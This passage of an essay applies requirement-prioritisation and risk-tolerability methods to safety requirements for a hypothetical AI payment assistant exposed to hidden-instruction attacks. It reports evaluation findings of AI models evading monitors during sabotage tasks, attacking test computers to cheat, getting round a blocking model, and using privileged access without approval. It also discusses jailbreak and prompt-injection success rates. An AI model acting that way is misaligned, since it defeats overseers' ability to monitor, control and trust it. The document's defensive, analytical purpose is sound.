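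The DSDM Consortium also asks whether the team can split the requirement, and says that a list on which everything looks like a must often needs more splitting. For example, a team can usefully split "Protect the customer's money" into approval, caps and screening. But a team can also split a must into pieces that each look dispensable. Suppose three safeguards each miss one attack in ten. If they fail independently, one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. Removing one safeguard raises that to one in 100, and removing two raises it to one in ten. Safeguards that share a weakness let more attacks through. After sorting the pieces, the team should ask what happens if it drops all the lower-ranked ones together. The Consortium similarly warns that minor defects can add up to a serious problem that no single failed criterion reveals.

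One requirement can have criteria at two levels. The Agile Business Consortium gives the example of a back-up system that should restore service within four hours but must do so within 24. For the assistant, the must level might be obeying no more than 0.5 per cent of hidden instructions in a test, and the should level no more than 0.1 per cent. The company has to base the must level on the harm it is trying to prevent. A stricter limit also takes more testing to confirm. Even if the assistant never obeys a hidden instruction, the team needs about 600 attempts to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 0.5 per cent, and about 3,000 for 0.1 per cent. That confidence applies only to attacks like those in the test.

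### The burden of proof

The Agile Business Consortium suggests starting every requirement as a Won't Have and making people justify a higher priority. This is a good way to keep a feature list short, but it leaves out a safeguard if nobody argues for it or the evidence is still incomplete.

British safety law starts from the opposite position. Employers have to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Court of Appeal explained the test in 1949, in *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and can omit a measure only by showing that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

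The law on workplace safety wouldn't cover fraud against the assistant's customers, but the company could apply the same test. Suppose the automatic screening would cost £60,000 and prevent an expected £40,000 of fraud. Under an ordinary cost-benefit comparison, the company would leave it out. Under HSE's test, it would probably have to build it, because a company can leave out a measure only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE sets no fixed ratio, but it expects a company to accept a greater disproportion when the risk is larger.

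Time counts as part of the sacrifice, so a deadline matters under ALARP, but less than in DSDM, where a team may drop a should just to meet a fixed date. By HSE's reasoning, the company would have to show that the delay needed to meet the requirement was out of all proportion to the risk. It couldn't justify the gap by arguing that it would last only a few weeks. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) says that if good practice calls for a guard on a machine, the guard has to be there however briefly anyone uses the machine.

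Both starting points can work on the same list. Features, including risky ones such as payments, begin as Won't Haves, and the people who want them have to justify adding them. Once a feature is in, its safety requirements begin as musts, and anyone who wants to lower one has to justify the change. This will produce too many musts at first. The company should be able to lower some of them by applying the sorting questions, and if it can't, it has learned that the feature needs more safety work than it expected.

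### Who may set or lower a priority

In DSDM, the business side sets the priorities. The Business Visionary approves the Prioritised Requirements List and any change that significantly alters its balance. Team members should question any must that doesn't seem to be essential, and the Visionary or a Business Ambassador, the team's day-to-day business representative, then has to explain why it is a must. Unresolved disputes go to the Business Sponsor, who holds the budget. The Consortium's MoSCoW guidance doesn't include a similar way to question a requirement that someone has ranked too low.

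Before deployment, the Technical Coordinator approves the product as technically fit, which is the closest thing DSDM has to a safety sign-off. But the Technical Coordinator also controls the technical design, so they would be judging their own work. Legal and regulatory specialists can join as Business Advisors, but they only advise and don't make decisions. DSDM lets the independent tester work on the same team and to the same deadline as the developer, so the tester isn't a full substitute for an independent safety sign-off.

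Some industries have a much stronger check. In Britain, companies need consent from the Health and Safety Executive for certain high-risk activities. AI companies' arrangements are somewhere in between. At OpenAI, for instance, a safety group reviews the evidence but the chief executive makes the decision.

A sensible rule for the payment assistant would let anyone propose raising the priority of a safety requirement, but let only a safety lead outside the project lower it. The rule should also cover coulds, which a DSDM team can normally drop without asking. The reason for lowering a requirement should be about the risk, not about a late project. HSE tells its inspectors that relaxing a control should be exceptional, such as when new evidence shows that a substance is far less toxic than people thought, or when the number of people exposed to it has fallen sharply.

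The drawback is that a safety lead who takes the blame for accidents but never for delays has a strong incentive to refuse. Refusals should therefore need a written explanation too, and the project should be able to ask for a second opinion. The UK Government's *Ways of Working* (2025), a set of principles for the nuclear industry, recommends a similar route for companies that disagree with a regulator.

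### Three regions of risk

The safety lead still has to decide how much risk is too much. HSE's established method, first published in 1988 and set out again in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, divides risks into three regions.

| Region | One person's risk of death in a year | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them | The activity stops unless the company can reduce the risk, whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases |
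| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in 1 million | The activity can go ahead if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | HSE usually asks for nothing more |

HSE sets a separate limit for disasters. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated chance is higher than 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on the risk that ministers had judged barely tolerable around the industrial sites at Canvey Island. It applies the limit directly only to major industrial installations.

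HSE calls all these figures guidelines and says the upper limits "rarely bite". In construction, for example, the death rate in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 21,000. The framework is still in use, and in June 2025 HSE said it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but had no plans to change the principles behind the three regions.

A team can use the regions, which classify risks, to sort requirements by asking which region the risk would fall into without the requirement. If the risk would be unacceptable, the requirement is a must. If it would still be broadly acceptable, the requirement can be a could. If it would be tolerable, the company still has to take every reasonably practicable measure, so the requirement is a should only if meeting it by the release date would take a grossly disproportionate effort or delay. A team that follows HSE's logic will therefore end up with fewer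 shoulds than a DSDM planner would expect.

An AI company shouldn't copy the figures themselves. HSE did not apply its limits for nuclear power unchanged to other industries, because people accept some risks more readily than others. Many companies use HSE's boundaries to assess their own sites, which Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. If a product with 100 million users exposed each of them to a 1 in 1 million risk of death per year, it would kill about 100 people a year, which few would call broadly acceptable. The company's risk estimates would also be poor, because nobody has records for a new model comparable to the decades of records that chemical plant operators have on how valves and tanks fail.

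A low average risk can also hide a much higher risk to some people. In the late 1990s, the yearly risk of dying from the use of gas in Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million, well inside the broadly acceptable region. HSE still took firm action, because some landlords were putting their tenants, often young people, in greater danger by avoiding the cost of simple safety checks. The payment assistant could look safe on average while exposing older customers to far more fraud.

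The company can still use the structure and set its own thresholds. It might rule out any release in which a single hidden instruction could empty an account, and accept errors of a few pounds that it refunds automatically. For risks between these two, it would have to adopt each further safeguard or justify leaving it out.

### Is any safety requirement negotiable?

Some people would object to sorting safety requirements at all. The company gains from an early release, while customers and strangers bear much of the risk, often without knowing it, and their right to protection shouldn't depend on how the project is going. A practical objection is that once a team has marked a safeguard as a "should", everyone knows what to cut when time runs short, and harm such as a leaked email is permanent.

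The opposing view is that safety comes in degrees. HSE accepts that some accidents will happen even when a risk is as low as reasonably practicable, because only stopping the activity would remove the risk entirely. There is always another test to run or another filter to add, so a company that made every possible measure a must could never release anything. More likely, its staff would stop writing down measures they knew they lacked the resources to carry out.

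Safety measures also have drawbacks for the people they protect. Suppose that 50 of the assistant's 100,000 weekly payments result from hidden instructions. One setting of the automatic screening catches 45 of them and wrongly holds up 1 per cent of genuine payments, or about 1,000. A stricter setting catches 49 but holds up 5 per cent, or about 5,000. The stricter setting would stop four more thefts a week but delay about 4,000 more genuine payments, some of them for rent or medicine. If genuine payments are held up often enough, customers may start approving every warning without reading it, and the stricter setting could leave them less safe. The UK Government describes the same problem in the nuclear industry, where overly cautious decisions have sometimes increased another kind of risk or reduced a benefit.

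HSE's framework combines both positions. In the unacceptable region, people's right to protection comes first and benefits don't count. Below it, HSE weighs costs against benefits but gives extra weight to safety. This seems right for an AI release too. The objectors are right that a company shouldn't trade away the minimum level of protection, which in DSDM's terms means treating it as quality. Above that minimum, the company has to make trade-offs anyway, and refusing to acknowledge them would only hide them.

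### Six requirements for the payment assistant

The company might sort six of the assistant's safety requirements like this:

| Requirement | Priority | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The customer approves each payment on a screen that takes the payee and amount from the payment system | Must | Without it, one hidden instruction could send money to a thief |
| The assistant obeys few hidden instructions in testing | Must at 0.5 per cent, should at 0.1 per cent | The approval screen protects money but not private messages |
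| Someone outside the team attacks the complete system and reports to the safety lead | Must | The other musts depend on this evidence |
| Payments to new payees stop at £100 a day per customer and £50,000 a day in total | Must | The caps stand in for automatic screening |
| Software screens payments for signs of fraud | Should | The caps limit the damage, but small thefts would get through |
| The company publishes a report on its tests | Could | No customer is at greater risk on release day without it |

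The limit on hidden instructions is the hardest to defend. At 0.5 per cent, an attacker who sent one malicious email to all 20,000 customers could expect the assistant to obey about 100 times, compared with about 20 at 0.1 per cent. The approval screen and the caps would stop or limit the thefts, but they wouldn't stop the assistant from leaking private messages through a web page. A safety lead could reasonably insist on 0.1 per cent as the must, and the business side would then have to show why meeting it was grossly disproportionate.

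Automatic screening is a should only while the caps are working. If the business side later wants to raise the caps so that customers can pay larger bills, screening becomes a must again. The team should write that condition next to the entry, because the person who asks for higher caps in six months may not know why they were so low.

The public report is a could because the safety lead already has the test results and, in this example, no law or policy requires publication. It may become a must later, since DSDM teams sort unmet requirements again at the end of each increment. If the company next decides to offer the assistant through banks, for example, the banks will need to see how it performed before they can give it access to their customers' accounts.

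## Checking whether the top 20 percent of safety requirements is enough

The payment assistant has only six safety requirements, but a real release could easily have 50. A team with that many may propose meeting only the most important 20 percent, reasoning that a few requirements account for most of the danger. DSDM seems to support this, because it is based on the assumption that most of a project's value comes from a small part of the work.

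### Two versions of the 80/20 rule

The DSDM Consortium assumes, as a rule of thumb, that a team can deliver 80 per cent of a solution's value for 20 per cent of the effort the complete solution would take. This is the Pareto principle. The Consortium uses it to criticise waterfall projects, in which teams spend a lot of time perfecting each step when an 80 per cent version would probably have been enough.

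The handbook's claim is about the best-spent 20 per cent of the effort, but it is often retold as a claim about the number of requirements. In that version, 80 per cent of a project comes from 20 per cent of its requirements, so a system that meets the most important fifth of them meets the needs of the business. Suppose a project has 50 requirements that would take 500 person-days in all. If the top ten need 300 person-days, a team that has set aside 20 per cent of the effort, or 100 person-days, will finish only about a third of the work on them.

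Neither version defines the musts. Any number of requirements can pass the handbook's tests for a must. The handbook also allows musts to take up about 60 per cent of the effort, three times the 20 per cent that is supposed to produce most of the value, so the musts can't be meant to be that 20 per cent. A payment assistant with no approval screen might deliver 80 per cent of its planned value by some business measure, but the company still couldn't release it.

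### Evidence that software faults are concentrated

Some evidence supports the rule, most of it about faults in ordinary software. In 1984, Adams studied which fixes customers of IBM's software should install before a fault had caused them any trouble. Installing a fix takes time, and the fix can introduce new faults. Adams assumed that each fault caused problems at its own rate as the software ran, and found that most of the benefit came from removing a relatively small number of high-rate faults, which turned up early in the software's life. For most faults discovered after some hundreds of months of use, a typical customer seemed better off installing the fix only if the fault caused trouble.

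Adams could estimate these rates because IBM charged customers by machine usage and so knew how much they ran the software. Jones (2020) points out in *What do we know about software reliability?* that most fault data include no measure of use. Without that measure, a researcher can't tell whether a fault caused few problems because it was hard to trigger or because hardly anyone ran the program.

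*Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) reports that, across studies from many different environments, the worst 20 per cent of modules (separate units of a program) held between 60 and 90 per cent of the faults, with a median of about 80. Downtime was even more concentrated. In nine large IBM products, about 0.3 per cent of the faults accounted for about 90 per cent of it.

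Fenton and Ohlsson carried out the first systematic test of the pattern in 2000, using random samples of 140 and 246 new or modified modules from two successive releases of a telephone switching system. In testing before release, 20 per cent of the modules held about 60 per cent of the faults. In one release, 10 per cent of the modules held all the faults found in final site tests and the first year of operation. In the other, 10 per cent held 80 per cent of those faults. Size didn't explain the result, since the 20 per cent of modules with the most faults before release made up only about 30 per cent of the code.

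Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić (2013), in *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems*, repeated the test on five releases of a mobile telephone switching system made by Ericsson. The 20 per cent of modules with the most faults held 63 to 80 per cent of the faults before release and 58 to 81 per cent of those in site tests. But removing every site-test fault would have meant working through modules that made up 50 to 92 per cent of the code.

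It is less certain how widely the pattern holds. Studies of it had each covered between one and three systems before Walkinshaw and Minku set out to analyse 100 in *Are 20% of Files Responsible for 80% of Defects?*

None of this research measured harm. Adams estimated how often a fault caused a problem, and the other studies mostly counted faults, so a misspelled menu and a corrupted bank balance could each count as one fault. Downtime comes closest to measuring harm because it is a consequence of faults, but a model can leak private messages without any downtime.

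### Fifty hazards and one bad year

Suppose the payment assistant has 50 known hazards, each of which could be removed by meeting its own safety requirement. Together the hazards cause ten incidents a year, and the ten most frequent hazards cause eight of those. By meeting the requirements for these ten hazards, 20 per cent of the total, the team prevents 80 per cent of the incidents, which fits the 80/20 rule exactly.

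If an incident means a payment of a few pounds to the wrong supplier, which the company refunds the same day, cutting incidents from ten a year to two is an excellent result. The company saves most of the money, because small losses add up much as the value of features does. A product with eight good features out of ten is worth most of what the full product would be.

The result looks much worse if a single incident would be serious, such as the leak of a customer's medical correspondence. The fixes prevent four fifths of the incidents, but two a year remain. If these happen independently and at a steady rate, the company has about an 86 per cent chance of at least one in a year (1 − e^−2), down from above 99.9 per cent before the fixes.

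To bring the chance of a leak down to 10 per cent, the team would have to reduce the expected number of incidents to about 0.1 a year. If the 40 remaining hazards are equally frequent, each causes an incident about once in 20 years, so the team would have to remove 38 of them as well, meeting 48 of the 50 requirements in total. Whether the top fifth is enough therefore depends on whether the company wants fewer incidents or none.

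### Ranking hazards by severity as well

A 51st hazard might have only a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year but do 1,000 times as much damage as an ordinary incident, perhaps by emptying thousands of accounts at once. If an ordinary incident does one unit of damage, the original 50 hazards cause an expected ten units a year, and the new one adds another ten (1 per cent of 1,000). Fixing the ten most frequent hazards still prevents eight units, but that is now only 40 per cent of the expected total of 20.

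A supporter of the 80/20 rule can reasonably reply that the team should have ranked the hazards by frequency multiplied by severity. The rare disaster then moves from the bottom of the list to the top. If the ten frequent hazards are equally common, meeting ten of the 51 requirements, one for the disaster and nine for frequent hazards, removes 17.2 units of expected loss, or 86 per cent of the total.

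| What the team fixes | Ordinary incidents left per year | Chance of at least one in a year | Expected loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | Over 99.9% | 0% |
| The ten most frequent hazards | 2 | 86% | 40% |
| The ten hazards with the highest expected loss | 2.8 | 94% | 86% |
| 48 of the 50 ordinary hazards | 0.1 | 10% | About 50% |

The reply works for the example and is good practice in general. Boehm and Basili drew a similar lesson from the downtime figures and recommended concentrating tests on high-risk situations. But the ranking depends heavily on the 1 per cent figure, which would be a guess for a new AI product. If the true figure is 0.1 per cent, fixing the ten most frequent hazards removes 73 per cent of the expected loss, so the simple ranking was nearly right. At 5 per cent, the same fixes remove only 13 per cent.

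A safeguard against an unacceptable risk is a must even if it ranks low. For example, a 1 per cent yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 people is 50 times HSE's limit for disasters at major industrial sites.

### Attackers change the frequencies

Fixing one of the hazards discussed so far doesn't change how often the others occur, but attackers respond to what the team fixes.

Suppose criminals try to plant hidden instructions 1,000 times a month, 800 times by email and 200 times through web pages, calendar invitations and other routes. The team then makes email completely safe. If the criminals who used email give up, 80 per cent of the attacks stop. If half of them switch to other routes, 600 attacks a month remain, and if all of them switch, the total is still 1,000. The old figures reflect which route was easiest when email was vulnerable, so they are a poor guide to what happens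 once it is safe.

Closing the easiest route is still worthwhile, because the others may take more skill or reach fewer people, and some criminals will give up. But the team can't claim an 80 per cent reduction until it has seen what the attackers do next, and it has to judge the safeguards by the easiest route still open.

### What a 91.5 per cent refusal rate is worth

OpenAI's test of Astra against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, is a good recent example. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell from 41 per cent to 8.5 per cent, a reduction of 79 per cent. That is close to the 80 per cent expected from the most valuable part of the work under the 80/20 rule.

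However, an attacker can try again. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.915^10). Against Sol, the same calculation gives 99.5 per cent. An attacker would need about six attempts against Sol for a 95 per cent chance of success, and 34 against Astra. That is a real improvement, but a person might make 34 attempts in an afternoon, and a program could make them much faster.

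The assumption of independence is crude, and it can be wrong in both directions. Astra might refuse some requests almost every time and grant others almost every time. Someone who kept making one of the refused requests would then succeed less often than the calculation suggests. But a skilled attacker learns from each refusal, and once one prompt works, thousands of other people can copy it, so their attempts aren't independent.

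OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that is closer to this situation. The attacker can read the model's answers and change strategy over several turns. If the attacker has ten attempts, for example, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A team writing an acceptance criterion for a must should score it the same way, because a model can refuse 90 per cent of attacks and still be beaten by almost any patient attacker.

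The choice of attacks affects the result as much as the scoring does. OpenAI says it built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, so it expected those models to score badly. A comparison on such a set may overstate the new model's improvement. As a partial check, half of the prompts came from an attacking program that had supplied none of Astra's training data.

Test results for hidden instructions, the main concern for the payment assistant, vary widely. In OpenAI's own automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of them and Sol resisted 96.23 per cent. Judged only on Astra's 0.21 per cent failure rate in those tests, a payment assistant built on it would meet the must level of 0.5 per cent but miss the should level of 0.1 per cent. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, used 1,810 selected attacks on coding, computer use and other tools. With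 15 attempts at each scenario, it estimated a success rate of 8.5 per cent against Astra and 27 per cent against Sol. If the attempts were independent and equally hard, the rate against Astra would be about 0.6 per cent per attempt, which narrowly misses the must level.

### Safeguards behind the model

The system card's jailbreak tests leave out the safeguards that OpenAI runs alongside the model in normal use, so an 8.5 per cent failure rate doesn't mean that 8.5 per cent of attackers end up with a working cyberattack. These safeguards include classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs of cyber abuse, and later checks that find and disrupt abusive users. For users it considers high-risk, OpenAI also monitors across conversations and has the model refuse a wider range of requests.

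Suppose these measures stopped 95 per cent of the attacks that got past the model. The chance of success per attempt would fall from 8.5 per cent to about 0.4 per cent, and the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would fall from about 59 per cent to about 4 per cent. The 95 per cent figure is invented, but the example shows why a team shouldn't demand perfection from one layer without looking at the others.

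The calculation again assumes independence, this time between the layers, and software engineers have good evidence against that. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, cites experiments with several versions of a program, which engineers had hoped would fail in different places so that one could cover for another. Littlewood concludes that it would be too optimistic to assume such versions fail independently. Measuring how far they fail together seems to be as hard as testing the whole system. A jailbreak that disguises an attack as routine maintenance might likewise get past both the model and the classifier for the same reason. The team therefore has to attack the complete system, as the payment assistant's third must requires, rather than multiply the scores of its parts.

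The layers also don't all improve together. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra resists jailbreaks much better than Sol and is less likely to break safety restrictions overall, but is harder to monitor. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought (the working it writes out before it answers), and it sometimes succeeded when testers told it to evade the monitors while carrying out certain kinds of sabotage. A company that had lowered a requirement because monitoring would catch the failures would still need to retest the monitoring with the new model.

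### Rare failures in heavy use

The payment assistant makes about 5.2 million payments a year, so a fault that sends one payment in a million to the wrong account would cause about five wrong payments a year. A test of 3,000 payments would have only a 0.3 per cent chance of revealing this fault, so the team would almost certainly report, accurately, that it had found no such failures.

In one OpenAI test, Astra never tried to get round a second model that had blocked one of its actions, whereas Sol tried in 5 per cent of cases. OpenAI warns that finding no failures in this test doesn't show that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere. The results of its tests in simulated workplaces also suggest caution. Astra's rate of disrupting a service was 0.0 per cent without written rules about asking for the user's approval, and 0.3 per cent with them. The difference may well be due to chance,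 but a zero in a test of that size could be too.

To get closer to ordinary use, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its employees' tasks with Codex, its coding tool. It found that serious misbehaviour was very rare and Astra received about 53 per cent fewer of the more serious flags than Sol. Astra still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval. OpenAI treats the simulation mainly as evidence about internal use, because outside customers give the model different work.

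Some systems must be so reliable that no feasible amount of testing can show they meet the requirement. The flight-critical electronics of an airliner must fail less than once in a billion hours (about 114,000 years). Littlewood argues that nobody can demonstrate such a rate by testing, partly because it would take too long and partly because the test conditions may not match those in service. A less strict target can be feasible to demonstrate. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency originally had to fail less than once in 10,000 demands. When people doubted that anyone could demonstrate this, an analysis of the safety case for the whole reactor showed that once in 1,000 would be enough.

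An AI company that can't prove a safeguard is as reliable as planned can follow that example. It can check whether the rest of the system makes a lower figure safe, and change the requirement only if it does. The reactor's engineers relaxed a number because of what they had learned about the reactor, not because they had decided that 80 per cent of the original target was good enough.

### Hazards that nobody has listed

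Ranking by frequency and severity can't help with a hazard that isn't on the list. The engineer Philip Koopman has argued this about self-driving cars. If most of the danger comes from a great many different situations that are each very rare, a company that drives its cars and fixes each failure it finds may never make them safe enough, because the next failure is nearly always a new one.

Two cars can each have ten dangerous surprises a year, yet one can be much harder to make safe. If the first car has ten kinds of surprise that each happen once a year on average, its engineers will meet most of them in the first year or two and can fix them. If the second has 10,000 kinds that each happen once in 1,000 years, fixing every surprise met in the first year would remove only a thousandth of the danger. A payment assistant that reads whatever strangers write may be more like the second car.

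The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models shows how a hazard can get onto the list too late. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test in which a model faces extremely hard hacking exercises and can cheat by attacking the computers that run the test. Without its usual safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack of this kind in 55 per cent of cases, and Astra in none. The behaviour was far from rare under those conditions, but ranking it depended on someone first thinking of them.

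The list can also reflect where people have looked. In Fenton and Ohlsson's two releases, 93 and 77 per cent of the faults found before release were in modules that had none afterwards, so the modules where testers found the most faults were mostly not the ones that failed later. Two later studies found the opposite. Galinac Grbac and colleagues mention differences in review and testing effort as one possible reason for the conflicting results. An AI team might likewise put cyberattacks at the top of its list because ten people are testing the model for them and only one is testing for financial fraud.

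A team can guard against unknown hazards without being able to rank them. It can look for them with a mix of reviews, analysis tools and tests, since Boehm and Basili report that these catch different kinds of fault. It can also prefer safeguards that work whatever the cause. Littlewood suggests confining a system's safety-critical functions to a small, tightly controlled core. The assistant's approval screen does this for payments, since it gives the customer a chance to stop a theft even if the hidden instruction arrived by a route nobody had imagined.

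This is the best argument that a few safety requirements can be enough. A single requirement that money never leaves an account unless the customer knowingly approves it may protect customers better than 40 requirements that each block a known trick. But it only controls unapproved payments, so private messages still need their own protection.

### Ordering the work and deciding when to stop

The 80/20 rule is a sound guide to what the team should do first. If a few hazards cause most of the expected loss, the team should deal with those first, so that it has already done the most good if the project later runs into trouble. The fault studies support using the rule this way, although it is hard to predict which modules will cause problems. The team should also re-rank the hazards as it learns more, because each fix can send attackers elsewhere and each round of testing can reveal something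 new.

The team can't use the rule to decide when the work is finished. Removing 80 per cent of the known risk could still leave more than the company can accept, depending on how large the risk was to begin with and how much of it was known. The team has to base the decision on the acceptance criteria for the musts.

A pattern Adams measured in IBM's operating systems helps explain why the two questions are easy to confuse. As testers removed the faults they found, the chance that the next test would fail fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of tests already run. Each doubling of the testing therefore turns up about as many new faults as the doubling before it. If a team found seven new failures between its 1,000th and 2,000th tests, it should expect about seven more by the 4,000th and another seven by the 8,000th. Because failures become steadily rarer, the product seems nearly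 finished for a long time, even though testers keep finding new faults.

If the payment assistant followed the same pattern, which is far from certain for an AI model under attack, its failure rate would be about 0.5 per cent after 2,000 tests and about 0.1 per cent after 10,000. The first fifth of the testing would then be enough to meet the must-have requirement on hidden instructions, but only because the company set the limit at 0.5 per cent. If the safety lead had insisted on 0.1 per cent, the company would have needed all 10,000 tests to meet it.

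## Checking that the musts fit the time and people available

Running 10,000 tests takes far longer than running 2,000, so a requirement can be justified and still not fit before the release date. The same is true of the full list of musts. During planning, when the release is still easy to change, a team should compare the effort the musts need with the effort it has available.

### The release plan as a choice problem

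*The Next Release Problem* (Bagnall, Rayward-Smith and Whittley, 2001) models a company that wants to meet its customers' demands as far as its resources allow. It shows that finding the best selection of features is NP-hard, which means no known method can solve every large case quickly.

*Software product release planning through optimization and what-if analysis* (van den Akker, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2006) models this problem for commercial software. Four lines of the model are enough to describe a release with safety requirements. Each requirement j has a value vⱼ and needs aⱼ person-days of effort, and the team has B person-days available. The variable xⱼ is 1 if the release includes requirement j and 0 if it doesn't.

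| In symbols | In words |
|---|---|
| Maximise Σ vⱼxⱼ | Choose the requirements with the greatest total value |
| Σ aⱼxⱼ ≤ B | Keep their total effort within the person-days available |
| xₘ = 1 for every must m | Include every must |
| x_f ≤ x_s for every feature f that needs a safeguard s | Include a feature only together with its safeguard |

The third line includes every must whatever its value, so nobody has to estimate that value. If the team instead gave the payment assistant's approval screen a value of 50 points and treated it as optional, the best plan would leave it out whenever the same person-days could produce features worth more than 50 points.

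The fourth line rules out a release with payments but no approval screen, because 1 ≤ 0 is false. It allows a release with the screen but no payments (0 ≤ 1), though that wastes effort. If payments need two safeguards, the team writes two such lines, one for each. If either safeguard is enough, it writes x_f ≤ x_s + x_t.

The team should use this strict form only for safeguards a feature can't do without. Mougouei and Powers (2020), in *Dependency-Aware Release Planning for Software Projects using Fuzzy Graphs and Integer Programming*, point out that many requirements only gain some value from each other, and that a planner who treats all such links as strict will leave out useful work the budget could cover. They cite a simulation in which 2 per cent more dependencies lowered the best plan's value by almost 10 per cent.

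Cutting too many musts to fit the schedule is more dangerous than keeping too many. Mougouei (2017), in *PAPS*, warns that postponing lower-ranked security requirements can weaken the safeguards that rely on them. Mougouei suggests partly meeting some requirements instead, where the company can tolerate it. Under DSDM, the team would have to agree beforehand how much of each requirement must be met, and make that an acceptance criterion.

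A team doesn't need special software for a short list. Van den Akker and colleagues compared the best possible plan with one made by taking the requirements with the most value per person-day first. With 99 requirements, the simpler method lost only 2 per cent of the value. To check the musts, the team just adds up their effort. If the total is more than B, no plan satisfies all four lines, however the team ranks the other requirements.

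### Person-days that only some people can supply

Using a single budget means assuming that anyone can do any of the work. In a small example with nine requirements and three teams, van den Akker and colleagues found a plan worth 182 units of revenue when all the developers formed one pool. When each team could do only its own work, the best plan was worth 147, or 19 per cent less. Letting people switch teams a week at a time brought the value back to 182, even with their productivity in another team set at 70 per cent of normal.

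Switching is harder in safety work. Suppose the payment assistant's 150 person-days come from five people over 30 working days, and only one of them knows how to attack the complete system. If the musts need 36 days of that person's time, they don't fit, even if the other four people are free. A developer can't do the remaining six days of testing, because the team would lose the independent check. The second line of the model therefore needs a separate version for each group of people whose work others can't do.

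### Miranda's simulations

The choice problem treats each item's effort as known, but estimates are often wrong. *Moscow Rules*, a study by Eduardo Miranda first presented in 2022, uses Monte Carlo simulation to work out how much error a MoSCoW plan can tolerate. A computer draws a random effort for every item, adds the efforts up, and repeats this many times. The chance of delivering all the musts is the share of runs in which they stay within the whole budget.

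The main runs use the usual split of the budget, with 60 per cent for musts, 20 per cent for shoulds and 20 per cent for coulds. There are 15 musts of equal size. In the more cautious scenario, the effort for each item is equally likely to fall anywhere between its estimate and an upper limit of one and a half, two or three times that estimate, so nothing finishes early. Miranda also varied the musts' share of the budget, and reran the 60 per cent plan with a correlation of 0.6 between the efforts, so that items tended to overrun together.

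| Each must may take up to | Musts at 60%, independent | Musts at 60%, correlation 0.6 | Musts at 80%, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times its estimate | 100% | 100% | 49.7% |
| Twice its estimate | 98.9% | 74.0% | 0% |
| Three times its estimate | 1.3% | 26.9% | 0% |

The drop from 98.9 to 1.3 per cent follows from the averages. If each item takes between one and two times its estimate, the average is one and a half times, so musts planned at 60 per cent of the budget use about 90 per cent of it. If each item can take up to three times its estimate, the average is double and the musts use about 120 per cent. Larger and smaller independent overruns largely offset each other across 15 items, so the total is nearly always close to its average. The musts therefore almost always fit the budget in the first case but rarely in the second.

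When efforts are correlated, overruns on some items are offset less by savings on others, so the total varies much more. This lowers the chance of having the musts ready when the average total fits the time available, but raises it when the average doesn't fit, because a project can now come in under its estimates on most of its items at once. Even with that increase, the chance is only 26.9 per cent, which is still poor.

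In Miranda's second, milder scenario, effort follows a triangular distribution that runs from 80 per cent of the estimate to the same upper limits and peaks at the estimate. The musts then have a 70.5 per cent chance of being finished in time even when an item may take three times its estimated effort, or 59.8 per cent if the items' efforts are correlated.

The chance of delivering the musts changes quickly as their share of the budget moves away from 60 per cent. If items are independent and the effort each needs may double, a plan with 70 per cent of its budget in musts has only a 34 per cent chance of delivering them. With 50 per cent in musts, the chance is 68.2 per cent even if the effort may triple.

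The odds of finishing all the musts on time also fall sharply if there are fewer than five, or if one takes more than a quarter of the effort planned for all of them. With few musts, a quick one is less likely to make up for a slow one, and time saved on small musts can't make up for a very large one that runs late.

All these figures come from a model, and Miranda did not check them against finished projects. That is common in this field. *Optimal Development Path* (2026) cites a review of 102 studies, which found that many proposed ways of prioritising requirements had never been tried in real conditions. The simulations reliably show what follows from their assumptions, so a team whose work roughly fits those assumptions can use them.

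### Working the payment assistant through

Suppose the assistant's full list has 20 musts, covering both product features and safety requirements, and the team estimates 6 person-days for each. The musts then need 120 of the 150 person-days, or 80 per cent. If the estimates are right, the plan fits and leaves 30 person-days for shoulds and coulds.

Miranda's example of 20 equal musts planned at 80 per cent of the budget shows how easily such a plan can fail. If each must takes between 6 and 9 person-days, the average is 7.5, so all 20 take 150 on average, which is the whole budget. The team has about an even chance of delivering them all, even after dropping every should and could. If a must can take up to 12 person-days, the chance is practically zero.

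The cautious scenario may be too pessimistic. In a rough calculation with the triangular distribution, the same 20 musts have an almost 100 per cent chance of fitting the time available if each can take up to 50 per cent longer than estimated, and about a 40 per cent chance if each can take up to twice as long. So the plan might work, but only for a team with a good record of estimating this kind of task.

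Taking payments out of the release removes three product items, such as the link to the bank. It also removes the approval screen and the caps on payments, which are only needed for payments. The remaining 15 musts take 90 person-days, which is 60 per cent of the budget. The assistant can still find an electricity bill and compare tariffs, but customers have to pay the bill themselves.

| Each must may take up to | 20 musts, with payments | 15 musts, without payments |
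|---|---|---|
| 9 person-days | 49.7% | 100% |
| 12 person-days | 0% | 98.9%, or 74.0% if efforts are correlated |
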